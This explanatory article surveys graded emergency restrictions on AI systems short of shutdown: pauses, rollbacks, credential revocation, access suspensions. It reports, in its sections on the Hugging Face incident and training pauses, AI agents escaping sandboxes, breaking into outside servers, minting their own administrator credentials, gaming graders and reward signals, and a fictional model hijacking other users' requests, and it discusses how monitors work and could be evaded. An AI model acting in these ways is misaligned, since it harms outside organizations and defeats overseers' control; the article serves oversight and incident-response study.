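# Graded emergency measures for AI, short of a full shutdown

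## What lies between normal operation and a full halt

A graded measure is an emergency restriction on an AI system that leaves part of its operation running. A developer might pause the training of a new model while older ones stay in service, or remove a model's ability to send email but let it keep answering questions. A full halt goes further and stops all training and all inference (running a trained model to produce outputs or actions) for the AI systems concerned.

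The choice comes up most often with agents, which are models connected to software that lets them take actions over many steps. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a paper on company security, describes an imagined agent called SalesGenie that is allowed to read sales reports but tries to open a highly sensitive planning document. The agent and the employee who prompted it both have valid certificates, so the ordinary access check lets the request through. A second check compares the request with the teams that usually open such files, strategy and finance, and issues two challenges. If the logs then show signs of an attempt to exfiltrate data, the system revokes some or all of the agent's access, and in some cases only the security team can restore it.

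If thousands of such agents are doing this at once and nobody yet knows why, the operator can slow them down, cut off their tools, replace the underlying model or stop everything. Slowing them gives investigators time, but data keeps leaving at a lower rate. Cutting off the tools ends the theft if the operator has found them all. Replacing the model helps if the fault lies in the model, but not if it lies in a malicious document that every agent has read. Stopping everything works in each of these cases, but it also halts the work of every customer who had no part in the problem.

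### The path of one action

These measures differ in where they interrupt the agent's action. The action starts from the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds a copy of them can run the model. A server loads the weights and starts an instance, which is one copy of the model working on one conversation or task. The instance by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model memory and tools, carries out the tool calls the model writes, returns the results and prompts the model for the next step. To open the planning document, the harness needs a credential, such as a key that the document store accepts. The request then crosses a network to an outside system, where it takes effect.

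Engineers can build these stages so that an operator can cut one without affecting the others. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a hosted service in which the harness runs separately from the sandbox, the closed-off environment where the agent's code executes. The service keeps credentials outside the sandbox and records every model call, tool call and result in a separate log. In the older arrangement, the agent ran next to the credentials, and a run was lost when its container died. With the separate log, operators can stop a suspect agent in an emergency without destroying the record of what it did. With the same aim, *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends revoking the agent's credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic, freezing its queues and taking a snapshot of the sandbox for investigators.

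| Point on the path | Measure that cuts there | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Before the weights are final | Pausing training | Models already in service |
| Weights | Rollback: replacing a model in service with an earlier version | The service, on the older model |
| Start of a running instance | Suspending access for some or all users | Work for anyone who keeps access |
| Running instances | Throttling: limiting how fast a model may work, how many instances run or how much computing power they get | The same kind of work, more slowly or in smaller volume |
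| Weights and harness together | Safe mode: a weaker model, with human approval for consequential actions | Routine work |
| Credential | Revocation: cancelling the credentials that let an agent use a tool, network, account or means of payment | The model itself, and any tool whose credential is still valid |
| Network | Isolating a data center or cloud region | Work inside the isolated site |

The table has no row for the outside system because the operator usually has no power there. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that was told to post the results of a benchmark run only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's rules asked for results to be posted on GitHub, a public code site. The model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, found one, and posted to GitHub too. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but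 other participants had already seen the method and were using it in their own entries.

If an agent has a memory, blocking a bad action may not remove its cause. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes this as the difference between blocking an event and repairing the state behind it. If a false note in the agent's memory led to a bad request, cutting the network stops the request but leaves the note in place, and the agent may read it again once the connection returns.

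### Six types of failure

What to shut off depends on what has gone wrong. The simplest case is a defect in one model release. For example, Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientific text, after it made things up. Such a defect involves no strategy by the model to resist repair, so going back to a sound release should fix it.

In a cascade, also, no single system is to blame. Many AI systems interact faster than people can intervene, though none of them intends harm. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, likens this to a stock market flash crash and imagines automated systems competing for resources until they drain an energy supply or a market's liquidity. Each system may be working as its builders intended, so replacing one might change little, while slowing or disconnecting them breaks the feedback loop.

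Hostile use means that people use a working model to do serious harm, for example to design a dangerous pathogen. Since the model has no defect, rolling it back helps only if the earlier version lacks the skill they are using. If the operator closes their accounts, they can open new ones.

In a scope breach, agents do things they weren't authorized to do while still running on their operator's systems. The GitHub posting was a scope breach because the model was pursuing its task by means OpenAI had ruled out, and OpenAI could still switch it off.

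Concealed misalignment is harder to handle because the model hides, when watched, that it is pursuing goals its developer did not intend. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) uses a fictional scenario to show how this might look from outside. A user asks one instance of "Model D" to develop a universal antiviral drug. The instance determines that it needs more computing power, so it breaks into the system that receives other users' requests, replaces some of them with parts of its own problem and collects the answers. Customers notice only that about 15% of their requests get unrelated replies, rising to about 30% an hour later.

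The last type is the escaped copy, in which weights or running instances exist outside the developer's control. For example, strangers might run a model on their own machines after someone leaks its files.

An operator rarely knows at first which of the six types it is dealing with. In the Model D scenario, the security team first concludes that someone has hacked the system, and only later learns from tests that the model was the hacker. One type can also turn into another, as when an agent that has overstepped its permissions copies its own weights to a server elsewhere. The most useful early question for choosing a measure is probably whether the cause of the incident will adapt to the response, which is the question behind Gruetzemacher's division of incidents into accidental and adversarial. A cascade stops when the operator breaks the connections that feed it, but a human attacker or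 a scheming model looks for a way around the measure.

### Five yardsticks

Measures as different as capping prompts and cutting a network cable can be compared by their reach, time to effect, leakage, reversibility and burden on legitimate users.

A measure's reach is the set of models, instances, users and machines it applies to. It is often smaller than one would expect from an organization chart. O'Brien and colleagues point out that some partner companies access a model through the developer's interface while others host it themselves, so a restriction at the interface affects only the first group.

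Time to effect is the delay between the decision to impose a restriction and the moment it takes hold. The acceptable delay varies with the failure. In 2012 a fault in the trading software of the firm Knight Capital cost it $440 million in under an hour, less time than many companies need to convene a meeting. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want some restrictions to trigger automatically, with manual triggers for unforeseen situations. The time before the decision also matters, although it depends on detection rather than on the measure itself. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, call for rapid, flexible containment, but warn that it may fail if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

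The Model D scenario also illustrates leakage, the part of the dangerous activity that continues after a measure takes effect. When more than 3% of replies are unsatisfactory, an automatic rule closes the service to everyone except a short list of essential customers. Those customers still receive unrelated replies to about 15% of their requests, because the rule restricts users but leaves the instance causing the problem running.

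Reversibility is the ease with which an operator can lift a measure and return to the previous state. It is an advantage in a cascade, for which Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs with a quick reset, like the halts that stock exchanges impose when prices fall too fast. Against an adversarial AI, easy reversal is also a risk, because operators may lift a measure too early, particularly when customers are waiting. Gruetzemacher wants each restriction in this case to stay until someone has verified that the threat is gone, because lifting it sooner restores the conditions in which the incident began.

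The fifth yardstick is disruption to legitimate users, which ranges from a slower chatbot to an emergency service losing a tool it depends on. An obvious way to reduce it is to exempt the users who would suffer most, but attackers can exploit exemptions. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, a company brings back an hourly cap on prompts after criminals and political groups have misused its agents, but exempts a list of safety-critical customers. In another, users of a leaked model are breaking through the output filters of "Model C", which has begun to give out instructions for making airborne rabies. Its developer considers keeping the service open for trusted customers but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but any measure with a list of exceptions has the same weakness if the accounts on the list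 are not secure.

### The toolbox of 2023

O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote their paper at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, at a time when most public work on catastrophic risk from AI dealt with testing models before release. They asked what a developer should do when a dangerous model gets through the tests, or becomes dangerous later because users have found new ways to extend it. Their answer was a set of "deployment corrections" in five categories, which draws heavily on earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues:

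- User-based restrictions block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list.
- Access frequency limits cap the number of prompts, function calls, end users or applications.
- Capability or feature restrictions range from filtering outputs and shortening the text a model can take into account to limiting how far it may set its own sub-goals.
- Use case restrictions forbid high-stakes applications, narrow a model to one purpose or limit its access to tools.
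- Shutdown covers withdrawal from the market, cutting the power, destroying the model, and a ban on redeployment until an independent review approves it.

Developers can combine these measures. For example, they might stop everyone except external auditors from fine-tuning a model, which means training it further for a particular task.

Having several measures instead of only a shutdown lets a company match its response to the harm. An output filter suits dangerous biological designs, where one answer can be enough to do harm, while a frequency limit suits mass-produced misinformation, where the harm comes from the volume. Companies may also hesitate to shut a model down. Shutdown can break the applications that customers have built on the model, which in certain industries could lead to deaths, and it can drive customers to a less cautious competitor. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after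 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, but neither product had been out long enough for much to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues fear that companies will be slower to withdraw a model that is built into many other products. Milder options would let them act early and as a precaution, with a low threshold for measures such as output filtering and a high one for shutdown.

This last argument is a forecast about how managers behave, and the paper has no direct evidence for it. OpenAI's handling of the model that posted to GitHub partly fits the forecast. The company paused internal access, added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, and then restored limited access. But the users were its own staff, so the pause was less disruptive than withdrawing a product that outside businesses rely on. Partial measures also have a mixed record in the paper's scenarios.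 In two of the three, the developer ends up withdrawing the model altogether, once because the partial measure had leaked and once because the developer expected it to leak.

The taxonomy's coverage is dated. Only three of its twenty entries deal directly with actions taken through tools, and it covers models already available to customers, not models in training. By July 2026 the idea had nonetheless appeared in a bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would have regulators consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), two members of the House introduced the bill days after OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during internal testing.

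O'Brien and colleagues caution that the toolbox works only where the developer, or another party upstream of the users, controls access to the model. This limit applies to nearly every measure above. They call the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for models whose weights anyone may download. The developer can close its service and remove the files from its website, but copies already on other people's machines will still run. The developer also loses control if the weights are stolen, and would lose it if a model copied itself to other computers, a possibility the paper describes as hypothetical. Where a business partner lawfully holds the weights, the developer depends on a contract that requires the partner to follow the developer's decisions.

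Cloud companies could close part of this gap. Most large-scale deployments, including those of openly available models, run on their hardware, so they could help identify who is running a harmful deployment and shut it down. But they would have to trace the harm to a particular customer, which may be difficult, and they could not stop anyone who runs a model on their own equipment. Escaped and freely downloaded copies also weaken the restrictions on models that are still under control, as in the scenario where a leaked model helps attackers get past Model C's filters. And if open models soon match the capability that led a developer to restrict its own model, the restriction prevents harm only until then.

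## Pausing training runs and research workloads

Pausing training takes effect earlier than the corrections O'Brien and colleagues list, while the developer is still changing the weights. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their training after their models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers. OpenAI paused training again, more widely, in September.

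### What a pause stops

A developer can pause one kind of work on a model while others continue. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large fixed collection. It takes no actions, so pausing this stage delays a more capable model but prevents no immediate harm. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, often by using tools and running code, and is rewarded for results. Pausing RL stops both the actions and the learning. Evaluations don't change the model's weights, but a test of hacking skill can give the model the same tools as RL, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. A developer can also stop every run in which a model can execute code or reach a network, whatever the run's purpose.

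A pause limited to training would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because they were being tested, not trained.

Stopping a run wastes little computation, because training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and whatever else the run needs to continue. If a run saves a checkpoint every hour, an abrupt stop loses at most an hour of work. After a two-week pause, the run can resume from the last checkpoint, but the schedule still slips by two weeks, or more if engineers have to rebuild the environment first.

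A checkpoint also preserves any bad habits the model has picked up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, during reinforcement learning (RL) on its model Mythos Preview. The model had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to add excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behavior, and changed the RL environments (tasks with their tools and scoring) so that the model would not learn it again. Pausing the run without rolling it back would have preserved the three days of training along with the behavior.

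### A model that acts while it learns

RL with tools poses a danger that pretraining doesn't. The model takes real actions before developers have finished shaping its behavior, and the reward makes it more likely to repeat whatever worked. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident shows both effects in the months before the attack.

On May 8, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent in a training run an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not reach. The agent kept trying, and attempted to misuse an internal server meant to supply software packages. It failed, but four days later another agent that was missing a file left a note on the server asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the server, partly by using information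 they had shared on it. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some of this activity.

Some of this behavior also succeeded. One agent, told to recreate a software library without seeing the original, got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time. Its interface didn't allow this, so it took control of the machine to change the time. OpenAI later reviewed the records of one of the runs that produced the attacking model and found that this kind of probing had become more frequent as training went on. Serious unauthorized communication between agents had also risen sharply.

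These findings are retrospective, and a behavior can become more common during training for more than one reason. An experiment by Anthropic provides more direct evidence about the cause. Researchers trained a model on 80 RL environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations based partly on that summer's incidents, the trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside companies. The same model misbehaved less before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models also misbehaved less. Another language model simulated every tool, so the experiment measured the model's willingness to attack, not whether its attacks would succeed. The experiment also used only flawed environments, whereas a check that spring had flagged a little over a tenth of Anthropic's real training mix. Anthropic does not think cheating in training was the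 only cause of the incidents.

If rewards do build these habits, an early pause prevents more than a late one. Stopping OpenAI's runs in late May would have ended both the actions and the training that reinforced them. By July the model already had the habits, and a pause could only keep it from acting on them.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had two chances to stop the agents before the attack. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm about activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents used the server so heavily that it became unavailable. OpenAI then took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weaknesses it had found and built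 a replacement. It resumed cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents reached the internet again on July 8.

That two-day stop is a warning about how to end a pause. OpenAI had repaired the damage it knew about, but the agents still had tasks they could not solve and a strong incentive to keep searching. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

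Between July 11 and July 13 the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, because they inferred it might hold material relevant to their tests. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, also took part, but with its safeguards reduced.

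Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20, after a new alert the day before, and stopped the ExploitGym runs. By July 23 it had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family and locking away the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and inference related to the model, including models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family that it had missed. Stopping the whole family took nine days, largely because a pause can only stop the copies that someone knows about. OpenAI has since started building tools that find and halt evaluations across the company by type of task, agent or workload.

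The agents had also left behind security keys that other models could use. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a different internal model found keys from the earlier activity on July 19 and used them to create a new administrator credential for itself. Pausing only the model that led the attack would have left those keys available to other models.

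### The slowdown of July and August

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company immediately responded to the incident by stopping inference by its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one by one. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads involving Astra, its next major model, were still waiting to move to better-protected systems. A pause on tool use also stops much of the research meant to make models safer, and OpenAI reduced this problem by moving safety and alignment work first.

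The same post disclosed a two-week pause, already over, in RL on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned RL run was still on hold while smaller runs tested the model's behavior and the new safeguards.

Hugging Face was only part of the reason for the pause. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its risk policy. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, points out that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. She describes the August measures as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products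 continued.

OpenAI also changed how it responds to warning signs during a run. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which read the model's reasoning and tool actions. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to prove that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

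Under this rule, uncertainty is enough to stop a run. In June, by contrast, responders looked at an alarm and let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Even if everyone keeps to the new schedule, an agent could still have about an hour between the first sign and the pause. OpenAI claims in its incident report that the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would have been ample time, but this is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight.

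Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers, though this varies a lot between workloads. The overhead continues after the pause ends. OpenAI has not published the full cost of the pause itself, beyond saying that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Experts told Forlini that the compute used to investigate the hack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

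### The September pause and training offline

The next breach, on September 20, tested the new rule. An internal model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It found a way onto the internet and consulted another organization's chatbot, which its task did not permit. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours. Staff had expected it to stop automatically, and there was confusion when it did not. The breach was detected fast enough, but stopping the run took several times longer than the rule allowed.

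OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, a wider pause than the one in August, which had covered only RL on models meant for release. OpenAI's October 23 announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), dates both the breach and the pause to September 20. OpenAI's full post of the same day, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, says RL training and internal inference resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, which also puts the start of the pause at September 20. Press reports disagree about the date of the breach, but this timeline rules out the September 2 date given by NDTV.

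The model had escaped from an environment that was already supposed to be offline. Since the summer, OpenAI had been replacing live internet access in frontier training with an "offline world" of saved web pages, where a model can still learn to search, browse and use applications. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company cut many of its research systems' outside connections after July but kept some for jobs such as logging and authentication.

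During the pause, OpenAI tested its defenses by having teams of agents, running on the models with the strongest hacking skills, look for ways out. They found weaknesses in almost all the remaining connections. Some agents got out of their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. In a passage that The Tribune quotes, OpenAI says it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that monitors would detect. But the test was harsher than real training in one respect, because researchers had given the agents code and hints.

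After fixing the flaws the agents had found, OpenAI restarted training without live internet access. Models still get browsers and coding tools, but these connect only to saved material, and agents may communicate only with other agents they are authorized to contact. This separation is weaker than physically disconnecting a data center because, as Exame notes, the systems keep the network links they need to operate. OpenAI says training and most evaluation don't require the live internet. However, saved pages don't respond as live sites do, so models that will later work on the web may learn some skills less well from them.

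Other developers may be taking similar steps. Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks before OpenAI's October post, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, which cites TechCrunch. It is unclear when OpenAI's restriction will end or what test the company will use to decide. OpenAI will keep it until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not describe them. Training without live internet was still the policy in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18.

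### Anthropic's pauses

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the day after OpenAI disclosed its first training pause, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require one. On August 31, Anthropic disclosed pauses of its own.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during tests. An outside evaluator's environment had an internet connection it should not have had. Anthropic responded by halting outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It also paused "higher-risk RL environments" for several weeks, although the incidents had not happened in training.

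Pausing selected environments is more precise than pausing a whole run, because the model can keep learning from the rest. But it requires knowing which environments are risky, and Anthropic had reason to doubt that it always did. In the spring it was producing new environments faster than it could vet them, so in April it froze all environment changes for about a month. It rebuilt the review process and restored flagged environments only after fixing them. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and Anthropic suspects that flaws that passed review contributed to the July incidents.

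For evaluations, the main new safeguard was a classifier that monitors for attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it is carried out, ends the task and alerts a person. RL needed a modified version, because a model that gets less reward whenever the classifier catches it can learn to avoid being caught. By August 31 most RL had resumed with the modified classifier. Some environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for an updated version.

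Outside cyber evaluations also resumed, under practices that Anthropic asked its partners to commit to. By default the model gets no internet access, and the evaluator checks this before every test. Prompts must state the limits as instructions, because a model that has only been told it has no internet access may mistake a real website for part of the exercise. Evaluators should also monitor the model in real time, end any run that leaves its permitted scope, and confirm that each task has a solution. This last check is relevant because tasks without a solution had driven OpenAI's agents to look for other routes.

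The RL pause is harder to assess because Anthropic's post gives no start date and no indication of how much training it affected. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* says it was probably smaller than OpenAI's two-week pause. It also treats the alert to a human as the most important part of the response, because a classifier that only blocks an escape attempt does not fix the model, and the attempt is a sign that something is wrong with it.

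### Which failures a pause contains

A pause works best against a scope breach in training or testing, when the agents are running on the developer's own machines and the developer can stop them without immediately affecting ordinary customers. A pause can also keep a faulty version from being released, provided the developer returns to a sound checkpoint or repairs the environments before resuming. It does not fix a fault in a model already in service.

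A pause also doesn't stop hostile use of a model that has already been released. It only delays the availability of a more capable one. It doesn't slow a cascade among deployed systems either. The agents in July resembled a cascade in one way, because discoveries posted on the message board became tools for other agents, and stopping the evaluations ended that exchange. But those agents all ran on one operator's systems, which is unlikely to be true of a cascade in a market or a power grid.

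If a model is hiding a misaligned goal, pausing training stops rewards from strengthening that goal and gives investigators time. The pause doesn't remove the goal, and a model that recognizes a test may behave well until training resumes. OpenAI found that some models in the July evaluations had tried to deceive the automated graders by altering their outputs or message logs. The models discussed this openly in their written reasoning, which made the investigation easier, and there was little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers. As Forlini notes, though, research has shown that such reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's goals, and a model that hid its intentions there would be much harder to clear for a restart.

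A developer's pause does not affect a copy of the model that has already escaped. Whoever controls that copy can even keep training it during the pause if they have enough computing power. A pause at one company also doesn't stop its competitors' training, which is part of why Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a coordinated pause mechanism that outsiders can verify.

### Who decides that training can resume

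Outsiders could verify little about the pauses of 2026. Neither OpenAI's August post nor Anthropic's names an outside party that confirmed the runs had stopped. In August Forlini said it was hard to tell whether OpenAI's new protections were adequate, because the company had not yet published its technical account of the attack. OpenAI brought in METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to study how the agents had behaved. Anthropic planned a METR review of its own incidents. Such reviews can show what went wrong, but they do not certify that a repaired system is safe to restart.

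A pilot review earlier in 2026 gives some reason to want that certification. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during the review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI judged its protections sufficient for the October restart, though it conceded that future models might find other gaps.

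Both companies resumed mainly on evidence about containment. OpenAI had run its own attack exercise and repaired its monitoring and shutdown systems. Anthropic restarted most of its RL with a new classifier while it was still studying why the models had misbehaved. In its assessment of the incidents, it later acknowledged that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behavior, including a hacking exercise deliberately broken so that it has no permitted solution. Resuming on containment alone is defensible if the containment holds, and OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment to prevent harm during training. The restart of July 7 shows that containment offers little assurance when the developer has tested only the repairs it thought of.

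OpenAI has tried to make the decision more systematic. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes guidelines from September 29 that call for tamper-proof records of what agents do and alerts that automatically pause a run before it causes harm. The automatic pause would address the delay of September 20, if it works when needed. The guidelines cover only RL training. OpenAI also now decides whether frontier training can proceed by using safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The evidence includes attack exercises that use large amounts of computing power. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the final judgment still rests with the organization that bears the cost of any delay.

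## Suspending model access, fine-tuning and downloads

Pausing training leaves every released model in service. To restrict a released model, a developer can block some or all of its users, disable one of its capabilities, stop customers from fine-tuning it, or remove its files from a download site. All four controls limit what people can get from a model, so they are better suited to countering hostile use than to dealing with a fault in the model itself.

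### Blocking accounts and tiers

Each request to a hosted model comes with an account's login or key, which the server checks before it starts an instance. The developer can block a single account or a whole group, such as free users or customers in one country. A cloud company that resells the model can do the same to its own customers, and a government can order either company to impose a block. New requests should fail within minutes of a block. The operator also has to end sessions already under way, or an agent that started before the block may finish its task.

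A blocklist shuts out named accounts without affecting other users. Each time a criminal opens a new account, the operator has to recognize the misuse again. OpenAI also uses a milder restriction with Astra, which refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. This harms a wrongly suspected customer less than a ban would, so OpenAI can apply it on weaker evidence.

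In an emergency, a provider can use an allowlist to keep serving selected accounts, such as those of hospitals and ambulance dispatchers, while cutting off everyone else. An attacker would then need access to a listed account.

In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered to a limited group of testers. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, members of a private online forum got into the model on the day Anthropic announced the release, using the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) adds that they guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from a startup called Mercor. The forum members were still using the model when Bloomberg published its story, though reportedly not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating and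 saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor.

A list is therefore only as secure as the least careful organization on it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company protects Daybreak, its program that gives approved security professionals fewer restrictions. Applicants must prove their identity and sign legal statements about their work, and OpenAI monitors what they do. Since September 1, individual accounts have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device used to log in. The key stops a thief who has only a password, but it does much less against an insider who is willing to share access, as the contractor's employee may have been.

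### The Fable 5 suspension

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive security work. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. By the night of June 12, Anthropic's customers could no longer use either one.

The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off some users, but the company suspended access for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to stop exporting both models to any country and to any foreign national, wherever located, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). American citizens in the United States could legally have kept their access. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check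 nationality in real time. A developer that has not already collected the information needed to identify the users an order covers has to suspend everyone to comply.

Accounts of the government's reasons differ. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) traces the order to a call from Amazon on the evening of June 11. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to prompt a model around its safeguards, and Fable 5 had identified software vulnerabilities for them. Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, gave a broader reason: military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reports a suspicion that a group linked to China had already accessed Mythos 5. These reasons are compatible, but the jailbreak calls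 for better safeguards on Fable 5, and the suspected intrusion calls for a check of the accounts on Mythos 5's list.

Carrying out the suspension took less time than the dispute that preceded it. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the order and about nine hours after the call.

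O'Brien and colleagues had predicted that companies would hesitate to withdraw a widely used model, and Anthropic did hesitate. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". This only weakly supports the prediction, because Anthropic also thought there was little danger. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access itself.

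Anthropic's later tests support its view of the jailbreak. Less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. If these results are right, the suspension did almost nothing to prevent the behavior in Amazon's report, since anyone could get the same help from a model that was still available. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside experts also supported the company. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions an ordinary defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. None of this evidence concerns the suspected intrusion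 into Mythos 5, and a suspension made more sense as a response to that.

Customers still had Anthropic's other models. Notion, a workplace software company, disabled Fable 5 in its product and switched custom agents from it to Opus 4.8. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026), a copy of Notion's public status log, lists this as a minor incident lasting 18 days and 19 hours. The log doesn't record how well the agents worked on the older model. The partners using Mythos 5 for defense probably had a harder time, because they had been given it for abilities that Anthropic's other models lacked.

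Access came back in stages. On June 26, two weeks into the suspension, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, in effect an allowlist. In a June 30 letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote that exporting the models no longer required a license. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products worldwide the next day. The company said it would restore the model on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as it could.

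It is unclear whether the government had the legal power to do this. The order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and an expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power. Customers normally use these models remotely, and export specialists said the regulations don't cover remote access. Anthropic complied anyway, and Lutnick's letter had threatened criminal and civil penalties for refusing.

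There was also no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak has to be before a model is withdrawn. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's test results, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first criterion.

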